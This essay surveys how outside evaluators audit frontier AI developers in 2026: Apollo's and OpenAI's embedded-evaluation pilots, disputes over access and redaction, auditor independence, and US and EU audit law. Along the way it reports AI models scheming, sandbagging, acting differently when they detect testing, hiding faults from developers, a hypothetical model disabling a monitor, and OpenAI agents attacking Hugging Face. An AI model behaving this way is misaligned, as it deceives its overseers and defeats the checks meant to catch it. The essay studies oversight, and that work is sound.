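- **Checkpoint tests.** Evaluators can send a fixed set of questions for the developer to run on its checkpoints, or query the checkpoints themselves. Direct queries are more useful because evaluators can follow up a strange answer. The main risk is that the model's reasoning leaks in bulk.
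- **Data inspections.** Evaluators read the training examples and tasks, and the model's attempts at those tasks. A checkpoint test can show that a model schemes when answering the evaluators' questions, but not whether training rewarded it for scheming. To interpret the data, evaluators may need to know how the training method works, so this is the kind most likely to reveal secrets that fit into a few sentences.
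- **Process reviews.** The developer records each time it changed the training because of something it saw, and what it changed. Apollo expects this to be easier to share, since the developer can redact the record.

Apollo suggests starting with limited data inspections. A company could share only the training data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently, or the records of an old training run that rivals would no longer find useful. It could also keep the data private and run the evaluators' scoring instructions on it, though Apollo thinks evaluators would still need to read some of the raw data to write good instructions.

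Process reviews address the easily missed risk that repeated repairs can favour a model that hides its faults. A developer who sees a model reasoning about how to cheat may respond by training it on better-looking reasoning. Each repair may be sensible, but suppose each has a 90% chance of removing the fault and a 10% chance of only teaching the model to conceal it. After ten such repairs, the chance that at least one fault remains hidden is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. These numbers are invented, and Apollo admits that nobody knows how much of this training pressure is acceptable. Nobody outside the companies can find out until the companies start sharing the records.

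Companies may also worry about delay, since testing a finished model holds up its release. Apollo points out that evaluators can study a training run while it is in progress. Engineers would still have to spend time explaining the records to them. Apollo doesn't claim that useful bug reports would make up for this time, because developers are already good at finding the faults that cost them money.

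Apollo notes that financial auditors routinely see confidential information that could move markets, and that chip factories handle the designs of competing clients. So outsiders can keep valuable secrets, but a small research group might still be unable to resist a determined spy. A company might reasonably insist that evaluators work on its premises and devices.

### The pledges of September 2026

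After the Hugging Face attack, Apollo Research asked for access equivalent to an employee's. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, long before releasing it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. No amount of model testing can reveal these procedures, so evaluators have to read internal records and talk to staff.

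Anthropic pledged to have independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September with a pledge to do the same (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), company leaders presented embedded evaluators as a first step towards controlling the pace of AI development. Apollo welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

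OpenAI soon published its own expectations for outside assessors, listing four areas for them to work on and seven principles for them to follow, as Constantin (2026) reported on 22 September in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. It is harder to justify when assessors find that the company's own tests are poor, because people who already rely on the model would want to know that promptly.

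Apollo then narrowed down what evaluators should check. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make before it continues to build more capable models. They concern subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
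2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. Monitoring would detect reasoning about it.

Evaluators need training data and records to check the first claim, the model itself and time to test it for the second, logs of internal use for the third, and access to the monitoring system for the fourth. Dividing the work by claim also makes it easier to see what an evaluator could not check. If a company withholds its logs, the evaluator can still report on training but has to leave the third claim unverified.

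### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said the agreements met its commitments under a White House accord on AI. Mowshowitz finds that plausible and thinks the four are good choices, but thinks the agreements fall short of what Altman had pledged.

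Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest pilot with a published team size and length, in which a team of six works within OpenAI for four months, or roughly 500 working days in total. The team is to assess the four claims in two stages and publish two reports, one on what training encouraged and the other on the remaining claims. For the first stage, OpenAI promised selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, and relevant training data and test results. It also promised records of changes to training, access to its monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged, and conversations with researchers who could explain the context. If provided, this access would cover parts of all three kinds of training-run assessment.

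METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It may sample checkpoints, the model's attempts at training and test tasks, and the monitoring records. Within the agreed limits, METR decides what to look for, which matters if the company does not know where its tests are weak. METR previously tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found gaps, and the two have provisionally agreed on another test of it.

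Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has a shorter and narrower task. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing what the developers wanted). They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw chains of thought. They will also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents that set out OpenAI's case that its models are safe.

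Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. If it wants more access, OpenAI decides whether to allow it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got. OpenAI must also approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a workspace. The two intend to do a more complete assessment in early 2027.

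Goodfire makes tools for examining the internal activity of models. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but he welcomes it, and it may well make the models safer. It is hardly an audit, though, because a project whose main readers are the engineers who built the system does little to hold anyone to account.

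### What evaluators may publish

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can still assess them. For instance, if OpenAI removed the only example of a model disabling a monitor, Apollo could still report that it had found such behaviour and that OpenAI had withheld the evidence. Readers would then know that they had to take Apollo's word for the finding.

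Transluce has editorial control of its report on similar terms, but it also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public report will therefore cover only released models, although Apollo's argument for embedding evaluators rests partly on the dangers of unreleased ones. The full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as independent. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. Sending the findings to the committee is better than leaving them with the project's managers, but the public won't be able to tell whether the committee acts on them.

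The rules on talking to staff are stricter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo may publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

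Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that the company retrained a model four times after it tried to hide its reasoning. Apollo could publish this if the training records confirmed it. If Apollo couldn't see those records, it would need OpenAI to confirm the statement. The rule has some merit because employees can be mistaken and may reveal trade secrets without realising it. But it gives the company the most control over the statements that evaluators can't check, and there will be more of these when evaluators can read fewer records.

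Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because staff can tell evaluators what they are missing, as the caseworkers in compartment C could have done. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, responded that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

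The approval rule would matter less if staff felt free to ask for a meeting. But an employee who is worried about a model can't speak to an evaluator without the company knowing, and events at OpenAI a month earlier may have made employees more reluctant to do so.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

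The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, all three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a rule on sensitive information while telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, other employees may conclude that talking to evaluators is risky. A company could reduce that fear by writing down what staff may tell evaluators and having someone outside management decide whether an employee has broken the rule.

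### The dispute over Apollo's access

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disagreeing about the scope of the largest pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said the company was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence its decisions while discussions continued (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

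The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's announcement promised "selected" models and "relevant" data for a first stage, and Chen's reply also refers to initial access. OpenAI may have meant to start with a small part of one training run and add more later. Apollo itself had proposed starting with narrow slices of data, but as a way to develop methods, whereas the agreement was for an assessment of four claims.

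Apollo had access to one part of one model's training, so it could say something about whether that part encouraged subversion. It could say little about the rest of the training, and almost nothing about how OpenAI's staff use the model or whether the monitors work. In a memo that Faisal quotes, Nightingale similarly judged the access insufficient for the claims Apollo was supposed to assess. Nightingale also judged it to be less than OpenAI had promised in November, which was less than Altman had promised in September. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the original terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

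OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had acted on safety and not just talked about it. On 5 December, Faisal reported that Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating, so the final scope may be wider.

If it doesn't, Apollo Research can still publish something useful by declining to give an opinion on any claim it couldn't check, as the accountants who examined the NSA's accounts did. Its agreement allows this because Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo considers that right essential, and the dispute suggests it was wise to insist on it. Otherwise, readers of a favourable report in the spring might never have learned how little of the training the evaluators had seen.

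### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic made its pledge before OpenAI did, and outsiders have examined more than its finished models. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. According to NPR, the report raised concerns that leading companies are getting close to using AI to build more powerful models without human help. Nobody could assess this by testing a model, because it depends on how a company works. The assessment is the kind of work that embedded evaluators are supposed to do, though it doesn't show that METR had an employee's access.

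Short tests of Anthropic's models have had mixed results. In 2025 Apollo Research tested a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that it sometimes deliberately underperformed and showed strong awareness of being tested. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo lists tests of Google DeepMind's and Meta's models but no work inside either company. When it tested Meta's Muse Spark in May, Apollo found the highest rate of test awareness it had seen up to then.

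Critics can compare OpenAI's practice with its promises because the evaluators have published many of their terms and are allowed to discuss the limits they face. A company that lets no evaluators in, or forbids them to discuss their access, will not have a dispute like the one in December, so it would be unfair to conclude from that dispute that OpenAI is less open than its rivals.

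## What makes an outside audit independent, and what the law requires

Apollo Research could tell the public that OpenAI had offered too little access, but it couldn't make OpenAI offer more. An auditor from another organisation can still depend on the company it audits. To judge how much, it helps to ask who appoints the auditor, who pays it, who decides what the audit covers, who controls publication, and who can end the auditor's access. The answers often differ from one question to the next, even for a single auditor.

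### Who appoints and pays the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Experts see this as a threat to independence, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), because a company that chooses its auditor can look for a lenient one. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each of five auditors has a 30% chance of missing it. If a regulator picks one of them at random, the chance of a clean report is 30%. If the company can hire them one after another until one passes the model, and hide the earlier reports, the chance is $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%. Real auditors tend to miss the same things, so the true figure would be lower. Requiring companies to name every auditor they hire would remove most of this advantage.

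The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less. The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

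Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. By October 2026, Anthropic was working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It was also in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents had attacked.

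The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named was Faculty, Accenture's AI arm (Stan 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The Next Web, which published that article, had earlier reported that Anthropic pays for this work and admits that it shouldn't be arranged that way. A fee of $1 million would be a fifth of the income of a research group that raises $5 million a year, but hardly noticeable to a firm of Accenture's size. Accenture is therefore less likely to need the fee, though it may hope to sell Anthropic other services.

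Friendship can also make an auditor lenient. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants METR would probably have to withdraw. METR deserves some credit for disclosing these ties, since readers could not otherwise have taken them into account.

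Embedding evaluators in the company may make this worse. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that embedded auditors go to staff drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. But Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, and it's hard to see how they could get that while keeping their distance. Rotating the evaluators would help. The United States does this for financial audits of listed companies, where the partner in charge must step down after five years.

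Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about dangerous AI. An evaluator with strong views about AI could exaggerate a risk without taking any money from a company. The usual remedy for both financial and ideological bias is to publish the methods and let someone with different sympathies repeat the work.

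### Who sets the scope

An honest auditor may still mislead people if the audited organisation chooses what to audit. If the agency with three compartments asked for an audit of only A and B, the auditor could honestly report an error rate of 2% and never mention C. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers can mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. The warning is sound, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and might gain business from stricter standards.

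Giving auditors unlimited access and time would be impractical. A reasonable compromise is for the company and the auditor to agree on the claims the audit will test, and for the auditor to decide what evidence is needed to test them. If the company withholds some of that evidence, the auditor can mark the affected claim as untested. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo began with a similar arrangement, and their dispute was about the evidence.

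Outside experts have tried to settle such matters in advance. After Anthropic and OpenAI made their pledges, The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported on a letter, backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, that set nonbinding conditions for embedding evaluators at the companies.

### Full access without the right to publish

An audit could still be useful even if the auditor can see everything but is not allowed to publish any of it, as long as the report goes to someone with power over the company. Bank supervisors, for example, keep most of their findings confidential, but they can order a bank to change its practices. If the report goes only to the managers who run the system, the auditor is acting as a consultant, and the audit gives the public no more reason to trust the company.

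When a company can block unfavourable audit reports, the favourable ones become less informative. Suppose auditors examine ten companies and find serious faults at four, and those four block publication, so the public sees only six good reports. Readers can guess why four are missing if they know there were ten audits, but otherwise they will think that every audit went well. Auditors should therefore be allowed to announce that an audit took place, even if they are barred from publishing any findings.

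METR's work at Anthropic comes close to this case. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and list the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

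Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check METR's reasoning. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it, so another expert might have read it differently. Showing the unredacted report to a second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality rules, would test METR's judgement without revealing anything to Anthropic's rivals.

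The opposite case is an auditor who may publish anything but can see very little. The Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model were in roughly this position, and they still embarrassed a large supplier. Someone with only the public version of a chatbot could likewise show that it gives harmful advice, but could not find out whether an employee had tampered with its training data. For faults that show up in a system's answers, an outsider who can publish freely is probably more useful than an insider who cannot. To find poisoned data or careless procedures, an auditor needs inside access and has to negotiate what can be published.

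### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the companies feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals.

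The two sides also discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer might prevent leaks, but staff would probably speak less freely in front of one. An evaluator barred from working elsewhere depends more on its one client and can't compare how different companies handle the same problem.

According to Stan's summary of the rest of the Reuters story, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its work. It said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to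 approve whole reports, and said it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose when it has made large cuts.

These replies partly confirm the story. A new evaluator may well misunderstand a model, so it makes sense for Anthropic to check a draft for factual errors. But a right to approve the report goes further and is hard to reconcile with a promise of no editorial control.

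Reuters also saw a contract already in use, and later accounts disagree about whether it lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. Stan writes that it does, while Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that such contracts forbid this. Radar Digital's version seems more likely, because both companies insist on being able to remove confidential material.

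A company can influence a report without redacting any of it. Radar Digital also notes that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report after comments from OpenAI. Comments on a draft often improve it, but readers can't tell whether a change of emphasis made the report fairer or just less critical. Evaluators could publish the company's comments alongside the report, with any secrets removed.

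Amodei's proposal lets Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Some redactions are justified, since a report that explained how to make a pathogen, or how to train a rival's next model, would itself do harm. Chiodo therefore went too far when he told Krywko that a company that reserves such a right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". But the law professor Lilian Edwards has a point when she predicts that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Anthropic's competitors, for example, would like to have the evidence that AI is speeding up the company's research. The company shouldn't be the only judge of such cases, and a regulator or an agreed arbitrator could read the disputed passages and decide.

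### Who can withdraw access

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. Even if the company never threatens to do so, an evaluator who hopes for access to future models has a reason to be tactful about the current one.

A statutory auditor of a British company has a "right of access at all times to the company's books, accounts and vouchers". The law grants this right, so the company can't negotiate it away. Listed companies in the United States can replace their auditor, but they have to announce the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the auditor, who can publicly contradict their account. AI companies could adopt the same practice without waiting for a law. They could promise to announce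 any cut in an evaluator's access and include the evaluator's explanation, which would be a small burden for an honest company.

### Where financial auditing is a useful model

Financial auditing still has the problem of payment, because companies pay their own auditors. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts, and Andersen collapsed soon after. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites this as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. The case also shows that the fear of ruin didn't keep Andersen honest, and that investors had lost their money by the time Andersen collapsed.

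The United States then changed most of the arrangements around the payment. A committee of independent board members, not the managers, now appoints a listed company's auditor and sets the fee. The law bars the auditor from selling the company many other services, and a separate oversight board inspects audit firms. An AI company could copy the first two measures immediately, but inspections would need someone with authority over auditors.

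Financial auditors rarely argue about redactions, because their reports take a standard form that reveals no trade secrets. The auditor states that the accounts are fair, that they are fair apart from a named problem, that they are misleading, or that there wasn't enough evidence to tell. AI auditors could give a similar verdict on each claim they test, although other researchers would learn very little about how models go wrong from a verdict alone.

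Audits of AI companies differ from financial audits in other ways too. Accountants follow detailed standards developed over many decades, but nobody has settled what a rigorous audit of an AI company involves. An accountant can ask a bank to confirm a balance, but there is usually no outside party who can confirm how a model behaves when nobody is observing it. A developer may also retrain its model the week after an audit, whereas last year's accounts stay the same.

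### A proposal for graded audits

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed audits of the leading AI companies based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The proposal defines four assurance levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems with fairly limited access, much like the best outside testing at the time. At higher levels, auditors see more of the company's internal records and rely less on what it tells them. AAL-4 involves continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, and should be strong enough for countries to rely on in a treaty.

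These levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies, whereas the access levels of Charnock and colleagues describe what an evaluator may do with a model. The labels would make it harder for a company to present three days of testing as a thorough audit. Nobody yet knows how to do an AAL-4 audit of a leading developer, because methods for proving what happened in a training run don't work for large ones. The proposal also gives auditors no right to data or models, because a company has to agree to the audit first.

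### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed an accord with the White House on what it calls super intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no dates at first, but in early December the White House published some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

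- **By 31 December 2026,** each company will form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027,** each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on the last day of the year. The order is also odd, because the auditors come a month before the standards they might be expected to check.

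According to Anthropic's summary, the companies promised to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", but this gives an auditor no right to see any particular data or model. Desai adds that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring either a demanding critic or a firm that helped design its controls.

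### State laws and the federal bill

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the state trusts companies to choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies ways to verify what they say. The law does little for outside auditors and gives them no right to data or models. A company releasing a new model must disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but it can comply by reporting that none were.

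New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. It does not require independent audits or give auditors a right of access. Both states' laws still help auditors indirectly, because they can audit a developer against its published framework.

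Illinois goes further with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that contributed to the bill's wording, reports that it also sets "access, retention, and publication requirements for those audit results". These requirements concern the results of an audit, and the group mentions no right for auditors to obtain weights or training data, though it argues that auditors need access to a developer's internal systems to do the job.

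An audit of this kind checks whether a company follows its framework and the law. If the framework requires two people to approve every change to the training data, the auditor can look for changes that only one person approved. If the framework doesn't cover training data, a company could pass the audit while someone poisons its model.

Congress is considering a national audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on 15 September 2026 that OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the requirement that the largest companies submit their models to independent audits. OpenAI had never before backed a federal requirement of this kind. The bill gives nobody any rights until Congress passes it. OpenAI and Anthropic already accept the principle of independent audits, so the details of access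 will matter more.

### European rules

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is law. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their most capable models before release. They don't have to do this if the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

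Signatories promise to give a suitable number of independent evaluators "adequate free access" after a model's release to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. None of the American rules comes as close to specifying what auditors should see. The promise covers models but not training data, and the company can largely decide what access is adequate.

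The AI Act gives the European Commission a stronger right. The Commission may request access to a model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can fine a company that refuses. It may also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. Because these experts would not depend on the company for their appointment or access, they are on paper the most independent outside auditors under any of these rules. How good their audits are will depend on how often the Commission uses the power and whom it can find to appoint.

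### Whether there are enough auditors

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs the same roles as the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. AI companies want to hire the same people and can usually pay them more. For example, Ziosi's list of contributors to *Trust but Verify* shows that one writer has since joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

The shortage may be less severe for the leading companies than it sounds. Apollo's project at OpenAI takes about 500 working days. If each of the six signatories of the accord had three such audits a year, the audits would take 9,000 working days, or about 41 people working full time. That is many specialists to find, but it is feasible. However, the estimate covers only one kind of risk, and the many thousands of models that score job applicants or patients would need auditors too.

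Some states are trying to increase the supply of auditors and keep out incompetent ones. According to Transparency Coalition, Virginia has told a commission to recommend how to license auditors. California has passed two laws, SB 813 to develop standards for auditors and AB 1405 to create a public register of them. Only those on the register will be allowed to offer or carry out an AI audit. This should make it harder for a company to hire an unqualified auditor who is sympathetic to it. But depending on how the state defines an audit, the rule could also discourage the academics and journalists who found many of the best-known faults without anyone's permission.

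A licence shows that an auditor is qualified, but someone has to repeat part of an audit to check that it was done carefully, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Desai recommends independent quality reviews, and teams that combine technical evaluators with people experienced in auditing a company's procedures. Regulators could also plant known faults in a test model and publish how many each firm found, which would reward the most thorough firms.

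### Whether auditors' methods can keep up

Another objection is that auditors don't have good enough methods for the newest models. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but when the user appeared to work for an AI company, the models tended to be more cautious and reason at greater length. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, admitted that the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

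Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt replies that sampling ordinary conversations won't reveal new problems before they happen. Both seem right, so an auditor would want to sample ordinary conversations and also run tests designed to find new problems early.

Weak methods are a reason to draw modest conclusions from audits, more than a reason to have no audits. Much of an auditor's work doesn't depend on whether a model recognises a test. An auditor can check whether the company keeps tamper-evident logs, whether anyone read the monitors' alarms, and whether staff followed the published framework. Some firms also plan to repeat their tests often. Desai describes a new service from the American accountants' institute and a certification company that retests AI agents every three months. That is probably often enough for a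 company whose AI agent answers customers, but slow for one that trains a new frontier model every few weeks.

### Private auditors and government inspectors

A government can give its inspectors a right of entry, and the company can't dismiss them or threaten to hire somebody else. Government inspectors can also see classified information about what hostile states are attempting, and they can compare records that companies would never show each other. If they find something dangerous, they may also have the power to stop it.

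In practice the US government has mostly relied on agreements with companies. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government evaluate new models before release. The agreements were renegotiated from ones made under the Biden administration. An inspector who enters by agreement shares some weaknesses with a private evaluator, since the company may refuse to renew the agreement.

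Government inspectors also answer to superiors. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is an independent division of the US Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its staff were informally answering to an office of the White House. An administration that wants a company to win contracts, or is angry with its chief executive, might prefer one finding to another, though this arrangement doesn't prove that anyone changed a result. The experience of inspectors general, who have a legal right to records, suggests that instructions from above can matter as much as access.

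Governments are not necessarily more open than companies. In September 2026, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). By contrast, Apollo and Transluce published the terms for their work at OpenAI.

Private evaluators can hire faster than a government department, work for companies in several countries, and publish findings that would embarrass a minister. Their major weakness is that they can request access but cannot require it. They are therefore more useful where a law obliges companies to give an auditor access, as Illinois's will, than where a company can wait for an evaluator who asks for less access.

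Some companies favour an arrangement in between. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested one in July, modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA's members pay for it, but a broker can't deal with the public without joining, and a government agency supervises it. A body for AI would also need compulsory membership and government supervision. Without them, the companies would jointly control their auditor.

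The Gujarat experiment suggests a design that combines the strengths of public and private auditing. Companies would pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign private auditors from an approved list and check some of their work. The auditors would have a legal right to the data and models they need. They would send the full report to the public body and publish a version without the confidential details. The public body could still come under political pressure, but that pressure would be harder to hide because auditors from several private firms would know what they had found.
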